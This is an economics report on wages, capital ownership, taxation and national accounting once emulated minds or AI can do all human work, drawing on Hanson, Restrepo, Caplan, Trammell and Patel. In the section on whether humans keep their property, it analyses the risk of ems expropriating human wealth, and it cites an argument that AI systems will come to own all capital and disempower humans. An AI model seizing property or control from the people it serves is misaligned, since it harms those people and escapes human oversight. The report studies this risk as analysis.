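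Machines may never take over some accessory work, but this doesn't make it well paid. If replacing a pianist took 2,000 units of compute costing $100,000, employers would automate the job as soon as pianists earned more than that. The job stays human only because there are enough pianists to keep their pay below that level. In Hanson's variant with human-only jobs, by contrast, human wages kept rising because customers always spent a fixed share of their income on human service. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, for example by giving a patient a team of superb AI therapists. If some customers refused machines at any price, his limit on wages would not apply to the people who served them.

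Wages in Restrepo's model are tied to computing, as they are in Hanson's, but they don't keep falling. The model has constant returns to scale, so another unit of compute adds the same output however much there already is. Software that halved the compute needed for every job wouldn't lower wages either. Each unit of compute would do twice as much work, so A would rise to $100 and the nurse would still earn 500 × $100 = $50,000. If the improvement were limited to nursing, only nurses would earn less.

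The 32-fold fall in the table therefore depends on computing getting cheaper relative to food. In Restrepo's model, computers and the machines they control can produce everything, so an economy with more compute can also grow more food. But if land limits the food supply, food stays expensive while computing gets cheaper, and a wage equal to the cost of computing buys less and less food.

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't be lower than they were before AI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce at least their old wages there, given constant returns to scale. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible because a competitive market already arranges production as efficiently as possible.

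The proof assumes that compute and skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other resources, but he expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. The proof also leaves out the tools people in the zone would need, and a shortage of tools can lower wages in Trammell and Korinek's models. Because the proof covers workers only as a group, some of them could still lose.

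Pay might fall to subsistence gradually or suddenly. If compute is scarce, machines take over a job only when it becomes worth the compute, and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and software is holding automation back, people who do the last jobs that machines can't do may earn a large premium, which they lose at once when the software can do those jobs.

Even if wages held steady, they would become a tiny share of the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most 10^18 operations per second and that the economy's computers might eventually perform 10^54. If replacing a worker took as much compute as a brain uses, less than one part in 10^26 of that total could replace all eight billion people, and their share of output would be equally small. These figures are very rough, and a program might do a person's job with far less compute than a brain uses.

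### Life on a near-subsistence wage

In *The Age of Em*, ems are poor in the sense that they spend most of what they earn on staying running. They work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience, and few can afford children. But they don't suffer hunger, sickness or dirt, and they spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. Hanson told io9 that even spectacular virtual worlds would cost little compared with running an em's brain. In a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson 2012), he guessed that about 80 percent of ems would do office work at comfortable virtual desks.

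Short-lived copies would do most of the work. An em that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs three times as much hardware per hour of work as a copy that works for eight hours and then ends. Competition could therefore push pay in many jobs below what it costs to run a worker who rests. Workers who learn on the job would be worth keeping longer, because what a copy learns during the day is lost if it ends that evening. A copy could also retire instead of ending, since running it very slowly would cost little.

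Caplan doubted that employers would treat ems as well as Hanson expected. Hanson had argued that pain must be a poor motivator in advanced jobs, since employers hardly ever use it today. Caplan replied in his Econlib review that free workers would quit if their employers hurt them, whereas Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union used pain freely on workers who could not leave. If he is right, an em's living conditions depend less on its wage than on whether it can leave its employer.

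It is also unclear how close to subsistence their wages would be. In *Book review*, a 2016 post about *The Age of Em*, the blogger Peter McCluskey asked whether "near subsistence" means 1 percent above it or 50 percent, and thought Hanson hinted at 50. A commenter, evidently Hanson, replied with a guess that 10 percent is typical, with differences between individuals. The book's factor of four would allow wages up to 300 percent above running costs. The two figures are compatible if the factor of four is an outer limit for almost all wages and 10 percent is the usual case.

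Even small margins could matter a good deal to an em. If an em costs $2,000 a year to run, a 10 percent margin is $200 a year. This would pay for another 36 days at normal speed, or for a hundred years of retirement at a thousandth of normal speed. A 1 percent margin would pay for ten years of such retirement, in which the em would experience less than four days.

McCluskey also thought it at least as plausible to call ems rich people with high living expenses as to call them poor, and he didn't believe that any objective unit of value could settle which description was right. Hanson expects typical ems to run about a thousand times faster than humans. If an em costs $2,000 a year to run at human speed, a typical one would earn and spend about $2 million a year, nearly all on computing. That is a rich human's income per calendar year, but only $2,000 per year of the em's own experience. Many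 things rich humans buy, though, would cost the em almost nothing.

### Ways to keep wages above the floor

Giving every digital worker an income could fail to lift them above subsistence. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, if every new human or machine mind gets a share of some common fund, the population is likely to grow until resources run short again, because the minds that reproduce most will become the most numerous. In the lawyers' case, a grant of $1,000 a year to each copy would let Carla go on copying herself until the wage reached $1,100, which is $1,000 lower than without the grant. Each copy would still have $2,100 to live on.

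Disasters would not raise em wages much either. The Black Death raised English wages because it killed workers and left the land intact. A disaster that destroyed computers and ems together would leave as many ems per computer as before. If a software virus erased the ems but left the computers intact, the computers' owners could restore the workforce from backups.

Unlimited economic growth is a more hopeful possibility, but the economy would have to grow faster than copying increases the number of ems. Cultures that persuade people to have fewer children might also persuade ems to make fewer copies. But Hanson argued in 1994 that copies inherit their originals' values much more reliably than children inherit their parents'. The few ems happy to copy themselves would therefore soon outnumber the rest.

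A country might use strong defenses to keep out newcomers and limit its own population. This could protect its citizens' land and savings, but if they bought services from abroad, they would still have to compete with foreign ems on wages. A country might also limit its population because it would be richer with fewer workers and more machines. That could raise average income through the returns on the machines, but it could not raise the wage of a worker whom an employer can copy.

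Ems could also agree to keep wages up. Hanson expects most em wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, each consisting of all the copies of one person. A clan can limit its numbers and negotiate as a unit, and a thousand clans that know each other well might form a cartel more easily than millions of strangers. But one clan that broke the agreement could fill every vacancy in a profession by copying itself, whereas a company that breaks an ordinary cartel agreement can sell only what its factories can make. McCluskey interprets Hanson's book to mean that ems could restrain competition somewhat, but less than they would like.

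The remaining options are laws against copying and minimum wage laws. Hanson has answered such proposals in much the same way since 1994, when he wrote that without a world government a ban would only delay the change. In IEEE Spectrum, he predicted that anything short of "global and draconian enforcement" would lead to a huge black market in cheap robots. In the 2012 talk, he said that only drastic worldwide intervention could stop human wages from falling to the cost of competing machines. He told io9 that the further a minimum wage rises above the market wage, the more eagerly businesses will evade it with hidden copies. If a worker costs $2,000 a year to run and the legal minimum is $20,000, each hidden copy saves its employer $18,000 a year.

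The black market may be easier to control than Hanson suggests. A company could hide one copy, but a billion copies would need large buildings and a great deal of electricity and cooling. Hanson expects cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of em cities. His book also describes police copies that search private records, report only crimes and then end. They would make a law against copying easier to enforce, though they would have to search everywhere.

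Rivalry between countries is a stronger argument for Hanson's view. He expects the em economy to flourish in the few places that allow it early, and those places to dominate the world soon afterwards. If output there doubled every month, it would grow thousands of times larger while another country waited a year. If growth were much slower, countries would have years to agree on common rules before any fell hopelessly behind.

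In the 1994 essay, Hanson preferred a tax on copies to a ban. With a tax of $500 a year on each copy, the wage would have to rise from $2,000, the cost of running a copy, to $2,500. Hiding a copy would save an employer only $500 a year, so fewer would try it than under a ban. Humans doing the same job would pay no tax and keep the full $2,500. That is still far too little for most people to live on, but the tax could raise a large sum because there would be so many copies.

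## Where human income would come from

A human who competes with ems for a job would earn roughly what an em costs to run, which is too little for most people to live on. But human income also includes returns on property, pay for work that customers want only from a human, and transfers. Hanson relies mainly on property income. Whether he is right depends on who owns the capital when machine workers arrive, how much of the return those owners spend, and whether the law still protects the owners afterwards.

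### A fixed share of a growing economy

In the growth model, Hanson notes that income per human can rise rapidly while wages collapse, as long as humans keep a constant fraction of all capital. If output grows 45 percent a year, it rises 90-fold in ten years, and so does the income from any fixed share of the capital. That capital can include a claim on the wages of machine workers. People would either own the machines or lend free ems the money to buy their computers.

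In 1994, Hanson had described the conditions under which most people would gain. They would need to hold about the same mix of assets as everyone else, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, and a large part of upload wages would have to go toward repaying those loans. For most people, the asset that loses value is their own ability to work, so he suggested letting them trade part of their future wages for mutual fund shares. He also warned that people might fail to diversify and later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

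Suppose Ada and Ben each earn $50,000 a year when machine workers arrive. Ada also has $200,000 in savings, and Ben has none. Output grows by 45 percent a year, capital returns 50 percent, and wages halve every two years, as in Hanson's model with a high interest rate. All rates are continuous, and a dollar always buys the same amount. After ten years, Ben's wage is $1,560 a year, which no longer covers food at $5 a day.

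Ada's wage falls just as far, but her savings return $100,000 in the first year. After that, her income depends on how much of the return she spends.

| Part of the return Ada spends | Spending in year 0 | Savings in year 10 | Spending in year 10 | Her share of all capital, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $10,000 | $18.0 million | $900,000 | 100 percent |
| 50 percent | $50,000 | $2.4 million | $609,000 | 14 percent |
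| 90 percent | $90,000 | $330,000 | $148,000 | 1.8 percent |
| All of it | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | 1.1 percent |

The rule behind the last column is

growth of her share = interest rate − fraction of her savings spent each year − growth of all capital.

With 50 percent interest and 45 percent growth, Ada keeps her share only if she spends no more than 5 percent of her savings a year, a tenth of her investment income. Few people save nine tenths of their investment income. If she spends half of that income, she loses 86 percent of her share in ten years.

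Even in the last row, where her share of the economy has almost vanished, she lives on $100,000 a year, twice her old wage. Humans therefore don't need to meet Hanson's condition of a constant share to live comfortably, though they would lose influence over the economy if their share shrank. They might also have trouble paying for anything that does not become more plentiful. One of Caplan's readers at Econlib objected that rents would rise so far that people without land could not afford a place to live.

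Landowners have an advantage because nobody can dilute their holdings by making more land. If rents grow as fast as output, an owner can spend all the rent and keep her share. But at market prices, $200,000 of land would pay only about $10,000 in rent in the first year, and the rest of the 50 percent return would come from the land's rising price. Unless she sold land, she would be in the first row of the table.

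Very small savings would be enough if people made them early. If Ben invested $1,000 at the start and left it for ten years, he would have $148,000 and could draw $74,000 a year. If he invested the $1,000 five years later, he would have $12,000 at the end of the same ten years. This supports Hanson's view that a small part of the new wealth could keep humans comfortable, but it assumes that Ben can get the same return as everyone else.

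### Who owns the capital

In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson wrote that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages, and might starve without charity or insurance if machines took most jobs. He recommended insurance against this. People would have to buy it well before the danger was obvious, when they are least likely to want it.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel write in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent own no stocks. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded stock, and the poorer half own 1 percent.

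The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75, above the highest on record for any country, which is 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. But people don't hold the same mix of assets. Trammell and Patel put the coefficient for stocks at over 0.9, and the poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes.

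In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson listed real estate among the assets that would gain most. Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to do badly, since a house in Kansas City can't be used to make robots or energy. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana, but most of its value comes from the building and from being near other people, and neither becomes more productive when machines do the work. The two views are compatible if land gains value and houses do not, but a family whose only asset is a house on a small plot would still gain little.

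The assets that gain most may also be hard to buy. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, and most small savers cannot invest in them. Small differences in return add up quickly in a fast-growing economy. If Ben earned 40 percent on his savings while large investors earned 50, he would fall behind them by a factor of 2.7 in ten years.

Another danger is that the most valuable capital might not exist yet. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares today's owners to the landowners of the eighteenth century. Factories were a new kind of capital with much higher returns than land, and industrialists who started with far less soon became richer than the landowners. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay cites Beren's argument to predict that AI systems will end up owning the capital, because they would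 understand new kinds of capital before humans did, and that the human share will fall to about zero. This requires that AI systems can own property or control it in practice, because if humans own the machines, they also own whatever the machines invent.

Ems who own property could grow their wealth faster than humans even without better information. Hanson expected in 1994 that the most successful lineages of copies would be those that reinvested for the highest long-term return and gave up luxuries that didn't pay for themselves. Trammell and Patel similarly conclude that, in the long run, nearly everything belongs to people who start out rich, save the most, commit their heirs to do the same, and take the amount of risk that maximizes long-run growth.

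### The debate over Piketty

Trammell and Patel's essay examines the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because additional capital has so far made workers scarcer relative to machines, which lowered the return on capital and raised wages. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States. Once machines can do every job, accumulating capital will no longer have this effect, and they expect capital's share of income to approach 100 percent.

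Labor's share has not moved nearly that far. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, puts wages at about 60 percent of the economy. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share has lately reached 44 percent in the US nonfarm business sector, which leaves 56 percent for labor. Capital's share of the whole economy is lower and has changed less.

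These figures are weak evidence about automation. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and from firms raising prices further above their costs. It also says the evidence is mixed on whether AI is already displacing workers. A lower labor share need not mean lower pay, and the figures don't show who receives the capital income. A stable labor share would not be very reassuring, because in Hanson's model wages behave normally until machine workers become cheap enough to build.

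Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share may rise a lot but doubts it will reach 100 percent. Savers want perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year after depreciation. If the return on new capital falls below that, they stop adding capital, and capital's share might settle at 60 or 70 percent. Rapid progress also makes machines obsolete sooner, so investors need a higher return to cover the loss.

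Hanson's model already includes that loss, but growth continues because replacements get cheaper at the same rate. If computers stopped improving and land remained limited, Albrecht's argument would apply and accumulation could end.

Albrecht also writes that, unless capital grows without limit, labor's share falls to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people, which he considers an extreme case. Ems are perfect substitutes by design. Suppose that half of all workers are human when Hanson's fast growth begins. Ten years later, one worker in 5,000 is human, and human wages are about 0.005 percent of output if all labor, human and machine, receives 25 percent. Raising labor's share to 60 percent would make almost no difference to people without property.

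### Whether humans would keep their property

Bryan Caplan thinks Hanson makes the future sound worse for humans than his own premises imply. Hanson wrote that ems would marginalize humans. Caplan replied in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 percent of the industrial world's assets, nobody would call them marginalized. He said they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", as shareholders are in a company where other people do the work. Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that he had used the language of people upset that humans would no longer be at the center of events. He agreed that humans could own most of the em world, but only "for a while".

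Human wealth is worth something only if ems respect human property. Hanson compares humans in the em era to today's retirees. Workers don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because workers have ties to retirees and partly because doing so would endanger the legal and financial systems that everyone uses. In *Prefer Law to Values*, on Overcoming Bias, he argued that robots' values matter less than whether robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans. An attack on human property would then weaken the rules that protect the robots' own property.

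Caplan's objection is about time. Ems think so fast that they live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, he calculates, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent. The formula is

chance in a year = 1 − 0.995^n,

where n is the number of em generations in a year. Caplan's 40 percent requires about 102 generations. If ems run a thousand times faster than humans and a generation lasts 30 of their years, n is only 33, and the chance is 15 percent a year. Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two. Over two years the risk would be 28 percent with the lower number of generations and 64 percent with Caplan's.

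The calculation also treats the risk in each generation as independent, but the risk probably depends on laws and institutions that many generations share. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that these laws and institutions are so bad that each generation has a 10 percent chance of expropriating humans, and otherwise there is no risk. The average risk for the first generation is still 0.5 percent, but the risk over 102 generations is only about 5 percent. Caplan's figure is therefore not a good estimate, but he is right that an arrangement that has to last for thousands of years of em experience needs to be much more stable than one that has to last for two years of human experience.

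Hanson replied that he had offered less reassurance than Caplan thought. He had called a peaceful retirement "a reasonable hope", which is different from telling people not to worry, and he could say little about what would happen after the em era. This reply doesn't address the danger during the em era itself. Caplan said that, by his own argument, people would likely lose everything within one year, and he asked what was wrong with that argument.

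Caplan doesn't believe this will happen. He expects employers to copy the most docile people they can find, and such ems would be no threat. He means his calculation to show a conflict within Hanson's account. If ems are as much like ordinary humans as Hanson thinks, it is harder to assume that they would obey old property laws.

### Work that customers want from a human

People without capital might still earn money from capital owners if some customers care whether a human does the work. Hanson suggests that being served by a real human could bring status that an equally good machine imitation would not. Imas and Trammell call such work the "relational sector". As in Hanson's variant with human-only jobs, wages in this sector can grow with the economy if customers keep spending a fixed share of their income on it.

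In one case of the invented example near the start of this report, one human in a hundred owns everything, and each owner has $15 million a year. If the owners spend a tenth of their income on services from other humans, the remaining 9.9 billion people earn about $15,150 each, almost exactly what people had at the start of the example. If the owners spend only 1 percent, the others earn about $1,500 each.

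Income from work as servants and entertainers depends on the same conditions as income from capital. If the customers are human owners and their share of the economy shrinks, their spending on these workers shrinks relative to output too. If ems took the owners' property, these jobs would disappear. Rich ems might also hire humans, but few ems would be rich, and they might feel no need for a biological performer.

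The preference for humans would also have to be strong. Trammell and Patel note that automation can be full, in the sense that matters for incomes, even if some athletes and musicians are still human. Consumers only have to regard the machine-made version as a close enough substitute that they don't shift their spending to the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful. Nobody knows how strong the preference for humans will be once the machine versions are excellent and nearly free.

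### Whether lost wages could shrink the economy

All these sources of income depend on total output growing. Many people object that it can't grow, because workers who lose their wages stop buying things. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas worked out the conditions under which this would happen.

In his simplest model, firms produce only what consumers want to buy. Workers spend 90 cents of each additional dollar and owners spend 20 cents. There is also a basic amount of consumption, 38 units at first, that doesn't depend on income. With a labor share of 60 percent, consumers spend 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62 cents of the average additional dollar, and

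output = 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100.

Automation then reduces the labor share to 5 percent. Consumers spend only 23.5 cents of the average additional dollar. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so basic consumption rises only to 40. Output falls by nearly half, to 40 / (1 − 0.235) = 52, although the economy could produce far more. Basic consumption would have to double to keep output from falling.

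The model assumes that nobody invests what the owners save. When Imas added investment, output fell to about 37. To keep output at 100, firms would have had to invest more than half of it, which he considered unrealistic unless there were many more profitable projects. Hanson's economy has those projects. Machine workers earn such high returns that investors put about 70 percent of output into more capital, and firms buy that output. Lost consumer demand is therefore a greater danger if automation replaces workers without creating good investments. Imas thinks a fall in output is unlikely because owners would find new things to want, some jobs would remain, and governments would probably act first.

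Output can also fall because people save too little. Imas reports a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, *Robots Are Us*, in which people work when young and live on their savings when old. Programmers write code, and when technology makes that code last longer, their pay rises at first. Later, the accumulated code reduces the need for new programming, so wages fall and young people save less. Those savings pay for the economy's machines and buildings, so capital shrinks. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level. Capital falls by 65 percent and wages by 25 percent.

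This happens when people save 20 percent, but they are permanently better off if they save 85 percent. The result depends on savings coming from wages. In Hanson's economy, savings come from owners who reinvest most of their returns. If they all spent half, as Ada does in the second row of the table, capital could not grow by 45 percent a year. Each period in *Robots Are Us* also lasts 30 to 40 years, which leaves time for pension funds and governments to save instead.

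A lack of competition could cause a faster fall. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) models an economy in which one firm is the only seller of goods and the only employer. To hire more people it must raise everyone's pay, so it hires fewer than a competitive economy would. With Barkan's parameters, the firm produces about 100 units and pays 48 of them in wages, leaving 52 for its owners and the owners of capital. When machines become good enough, the firm dismisses everyone. The same capital then produces only 60 units, a fall of 40 percent, but profit rises because the owners keep all of them.

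Output recovers if the machines keep improving, and with these parameters it passes 100 once they are about two thirds more productive than at the switch. Barkan holds capital fixed and notes that for some parameters output doesn't fall at all. The result requires something close to a monopoly over both goods and jobs, because otherwise a competitor could hire the dismissed workers. The result is a useful counterexample to the idea that better machines always raise output, but there is little reason to expect a fall of this size in an economy with many firms.

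It is much easier to build a model in which part of the population loses than one in which the population as a whole does. In a simulation in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises total consumption, but households with low skills and little wealth consume less than they would have without it. A tax high enough to stop automation would protect their wages but lower total consumption by 15 percent and capital by 39 percent.

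### Taxes and transfers

Caplan wrote that humans would prosper while robots earned subsistence. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* replied that the real division was between capital and labor, as Karl Marx had predicted, and that if robots are mere machines, sharing the surplus should be easy. In 1994, Hanson had made a milder proposal to tax copies and give the money to the people who would otherwise lose, although he doubted that politicians would manage to identify them.

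In the invented example, giving every human $15,000 would take only 1 percent of output. A tax on land and other natural resources could pay for this without discouraging investment, since nobody can move land abroad or produce less of it. Trammell and Patel point out that such a tax could raise at most the roughly 5 percent of world income that goes to the owners of natural resources. In the example, that would be up to $75,000 per person, enough to end poverty but far too little to stop the largest fortunes from growing.

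*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a basic income can limit inequality in the long run only if it rises with total capital income. A payment fixed in dollars would fall further and further behind that income. The paper also finds that a tax on AI services, such as a charge for each token (the unit of text that language models process), would help only temporarily. As AI software becomes plentiful, a growing share of income goes to the hardware it runs on, and revenue from the tax shrinks as a share of output.

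Giving people capital avoids the need to keep adjusting a payment. Imas favors a national investment fund, like Alaska's, that pays dividends to every citizen. He would forbid people to sell their stakes, because someone who sold in an emergency might be left with neither wages nor property. But the fund would face the same problem as Ada. If it paid out most of its returns, its share of the economy would shrink.

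Trammell and Patel recommend a high, progressive tax on capital and on large inheritances to limit inequality. They acknowledge that the tax would slow growth for as long as it lasted, because people would save less in an economy that grows by accumulating capital. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in the simplest model, but it wouldn't prevent ownership from becoming concentrated.

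Albrecht objects that while production still needs workers, capital taxes would hurt the people they are supposed to help, because they reduce investment, which leaves fewer machines per worker and lowers wages. This is a good reason to be careful about taxing capital before full automation, but the objection is weak once wages are a negligible part of human income.

Governments could also start by taxing other gains. Jackson and Kanik (2026) model a period in which people still build the AI. Their pay rises faster than output, while the pay of workers whom AI can replace falls. Taxing the builders to compensate the replaceable workers can leave everyone better off. The tax rate has to rise at first to keep the replaceable workers' consumption at its old level and can later fall, but it has to keep rising if the goal is to hold their share of output constant. If one company controls AI, taxing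 part of its profits is not enough in the early years, because the workers' losses grow faster than the profits.

After full automation, the main obstacle to taxing capital would be that it can move. Owners can move it by building new machines abroad, without shipping existing ones. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. Trammell and Patel calculate that at 5 percent interest, it takes around a decade of investing only in the other country before the amount there is twice as large. At the 50 percent in Ada's example, it would take about ten months. Factories that need no workers could go almost anywhere, including places without a government, such as international waters.

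Countries would therefore have to agree on a common tax. They can sometimes punish tax havens today because most havens have small economies. In 2010, for example, the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America. But if output depends on capital alone, the country with the lowest taxes could attract so much that its economy outgrew the rest of the world's combined. Other countries could then no longer pressure it.

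## Whether digital workers count as population or as machines

In the invented example, paying every human $15,000 a year takes 1 percent of output. Digital workers receive nine tenths of that output. If they spend their whole share on their own hardware and power, an accountant who treats them as equipment would exclude that spending from output, and the same payment would take 10 percent. The status of digital workers therefore affects both total output and the population it is divided by to get output per head.

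### Three populations

A per-head figure can cover biological humans only, all workers, or all beings with interests, meaning those whose lives can go better or worse for them.

Counting only humans suits comparisons with the past, because existing statistics divide income by the number of people. It also suits questions about human living standards, as long as the figure includes only income that goes to humans. In the example, total output per human overstates what humans can spend, since most of the output goes to running the digital workers.

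Counting all workers, human and digital, suits questions about productivity and pay. An employer choosing between a person and a machine compares what each adds and costs, and doesn't need to know whether the machine feels anything. Hours of work are usually a better unit than heads, because software can work day and night. But a count of workers is a poor guide to living standards, because it leaves out children and retirees.

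Counting all beings with interests as population suits the claim that the digital population would be poor, because "Malthus for robots" describes a hardship only if the robots have interests. This definition includes a retired em and excludes software that does a job without having a life that could go well or badly. Taken literally, it also includes animals, which nobody counts in income statistics. It is the hardest of the three definitions to apply, because nobody knows which AI systems have interests.

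In *The Age of Em*, nearly every digital worker is an em, with a mind copied from a human's, so almost all workers have interests if ems do. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) considers that future possible, but also considers it possible that specialized tools with little personality or agency will do most cognitive work. In the second future, there might be a trillion digital workers but hardly any digital beings with interests, and low pay for such a worker would mean only that a machine was inexpensive to run.

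### Upkeep as consumption or as a business cost

Total output includes only final goods and services, so that nothing is counted twice. A baker's flour is excluded because the price of the bread already includes it. Oats for a farm horse are excluded for the same reason, but the bread a farmhand buys with his wages counts as consumption. Both the oats and the bread feed a worker, but the accounts treat them differently because they are based on the premise that production is for people.

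A digital worker could count as part of the population or as a machine. If it is a person who earns a wage, rents a computer and pays for electricity, its spending is consumption. If it is a company's equipment, the electricity is a business cost, like oats for a farm's workhorses.

When a company buys computer hardware, the purchase counts as investment and is included in gross output, which GDP measures. Only net output excludes it, by subtracting the value that equipment loses each year through wear and obsolescence.

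Suppose the digital workers in the invented example spend their entire $13,500 trillion on upkeep, half on power and cooling and half on hardware that only replaces old hardware. Hanson expects roughly this split between power and cooling and hardware for ems.

| Status of the digital workers | Total output, $ trillion | Output per human | Output per head of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | 15,000 | $1,500,000 | about $1,500 |
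| Equipment, gross output | 8,250 | $825,000 | $825,000 |
| Equipment, net output | 1,500 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

The power plants, computers and human consumption are the same in every row. If a government declared all digital workers legal persons, its statisticians could report that output had risen from $1,500 trillion to $15,000 trillion and that output per head had fallen by 99 percent, even though the economy was still producing the same things in the same amounts.

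The labor share depends just as much on this classification. If every human also works for $1,350 a year, human wages come to $13.5 trillion. The same data then show labor receiving 90 percent of output if digital workers count as persons, and 0.9 percent of net output if they count as equipment.

Growth rates can differ as well. Since the start of the example, output has doubled 6.6 times in the first row but 3.3 times in the last (ignoring the small amount of depreciation at the start). If the first measure doubled every month, the other would double about every two months on average. The two measures grow at different rates only while upkeep takes a rising share of output. In Hanson's growth model, spending on machine workers is a constant fraction of output during steady growth, so his figure of 45 percent a year is the same whether they count as population or as machines.

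The fall to $1,500 trillion is an extreme case because it assumes the workforce has stopped growing. In an economy that doubled every month, most new computers would add to the stock instead of replacing old ones, and spending on those additions would remain in net output. Earnings above upkeep also count toward net output, since the equipment's owner receives them as profit. So does the electricity used by a family's robot, which is household consumption, like pet food, whether the robot counts as a person or a machine.

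The larger total is useful for judging how much energy and hardware an economy controls, which matters for its military power, for example. The smaller total is better for judging what is left for humans after they pay to keep the machines running. A forecast that output will double every month is incomplete unless it specifies which total will double.

### Enslaved people in estimates of Southern income

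Economic historians have had to make a similar choice about whether to count enslaved people in the population when estimating income per head in the American South before the Civil War. The arithmetic is the same, but enslaved people were persons no matter how anyone kept the accounts, whereas the status of digital workers is an open question.

Easterlin (1960), in *Interregional Differences in Per Capita Income, Population, and Total Income, 1840-1950*, estimated personal income per head for each region of the United States. When the whole population is included, the South Atlantic and East South Central states are near the bottom in 1840, close to the two North Central regions (now the Midwest). Excluding enslaved people and their income puts both Southern regions clearly above the Midwest and closer to the Northeast.

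Easterlin gave dollar figures only for a narrower measure, the income from producing and distributing commodities. To separate out the income of enslaved people, he used a nineteenth-century estimate that supporting each of them cost $30 a year.

| Region in 1840 | Income per head, whole population | Income per head, free population |
|---|---|---|
| South Atlantic | $55 | $71 |
| East South Central | $55 | $67 |
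| West South Central | $104 | $157 |
| East North Central | $46 | not adjusted |
| West North Central | $51 | not adjusted |
| Middle Atlantic | $77 | not adjusted |

On this measure the Southern regions are ahead of the Midwest even when everyone is counted, so the ranking changes only in the estimates of personal income. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the other regions, because Easterlin puts Maryland and Delaware in the Middle Atlantic and Missouri in the West North Central, and slavery was legal in all three states.

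The South Atlantic figures imply that 39 percent of the population was enslaved, because

0.61 × $71 + 0.39 × $30 = $55.

Someone who removed enslaved people from the population but not their upkeep from income would get about $90 per free person, and would wrongly conclude that the South Atlantic was richer than the Middle Atlantic. Income and population have to cover the same people. The result also depends on the estimate of upkeep. If upkeep was $20 a year instead of $30, income per free person in the South Atlantic was about $77, the same as in the Middle Atlantic.

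One of the main claims of Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman's 1974 book *Time on the Cross* was that income per head grew faster in the South than in the rest of the country between 1840 and 1860. Critics severely attacked the book's data and calculations, but Weiss, in a review of the same title, reports that many economic historians agree with its major conclusions.

Lindert and Williamson (2012), in *American Incomes 1774-1860*, give a much less favorable account of the South. They counted people by occupation and social class and estimated the average income of each group. They find that the South was the richest region in 1774, even with enslaved people counted as persons, but then fell far behind. By 1840, white Southerners were poorer than free Northerners. Leaving out enslaved people, whose incomes were below average, raises the South's average income, but in these estimates not by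 enough to put it ahead of the North.

A figure for free people alone also does not show where their income came from. Roger Ransom, an economic historian, reports Gerald Gunderson's estimate that free whites in the 11 states that formed the Confederacy had an average income of $135 in 1860, of which $35 came from the work of enslaved people. In the seven main cotton states, the estimated share from enslaved people's work was 31 percent. In the invented example, the $150,000 that each human receives depends even more on workers whom a humans-only figure leaves out.

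Accounts can also treat the same individual as both a person and an asset. Lindert and Williamson count the part of enslaved people's output that they consumed themselves as their own income. They also include enslaved people in their owners' wealth and, for 1860, depreciate them at 11 percent a year. Statisticians would need to treat a digital worker in both ways if it had interests but belonged to a company. Its upkeep would count as its own income, and anything it earned beyond that would count as the company's.

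Even this treatment can leave out a cost. Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, argue that slavery was economically inefficient because slaveholders ignored the costs they imposed on enslaved people. If r is what an enslaved person's labor cost the slaveholder and c is what that labor cost the enslaved person, then

economic gain from freeing one person = c − r.

Output fell after emancipation, but they estimate that costs fell far more, for a total gain equivalent to a 4 to 35 percent increase in the productivity of the whole US economy. The range is wide because c is very hard to measure. Their lowest estimate uses the extra pay that freed people demanded for working in gangs, and their higher ones use the value people place on avoiding a risk of death.

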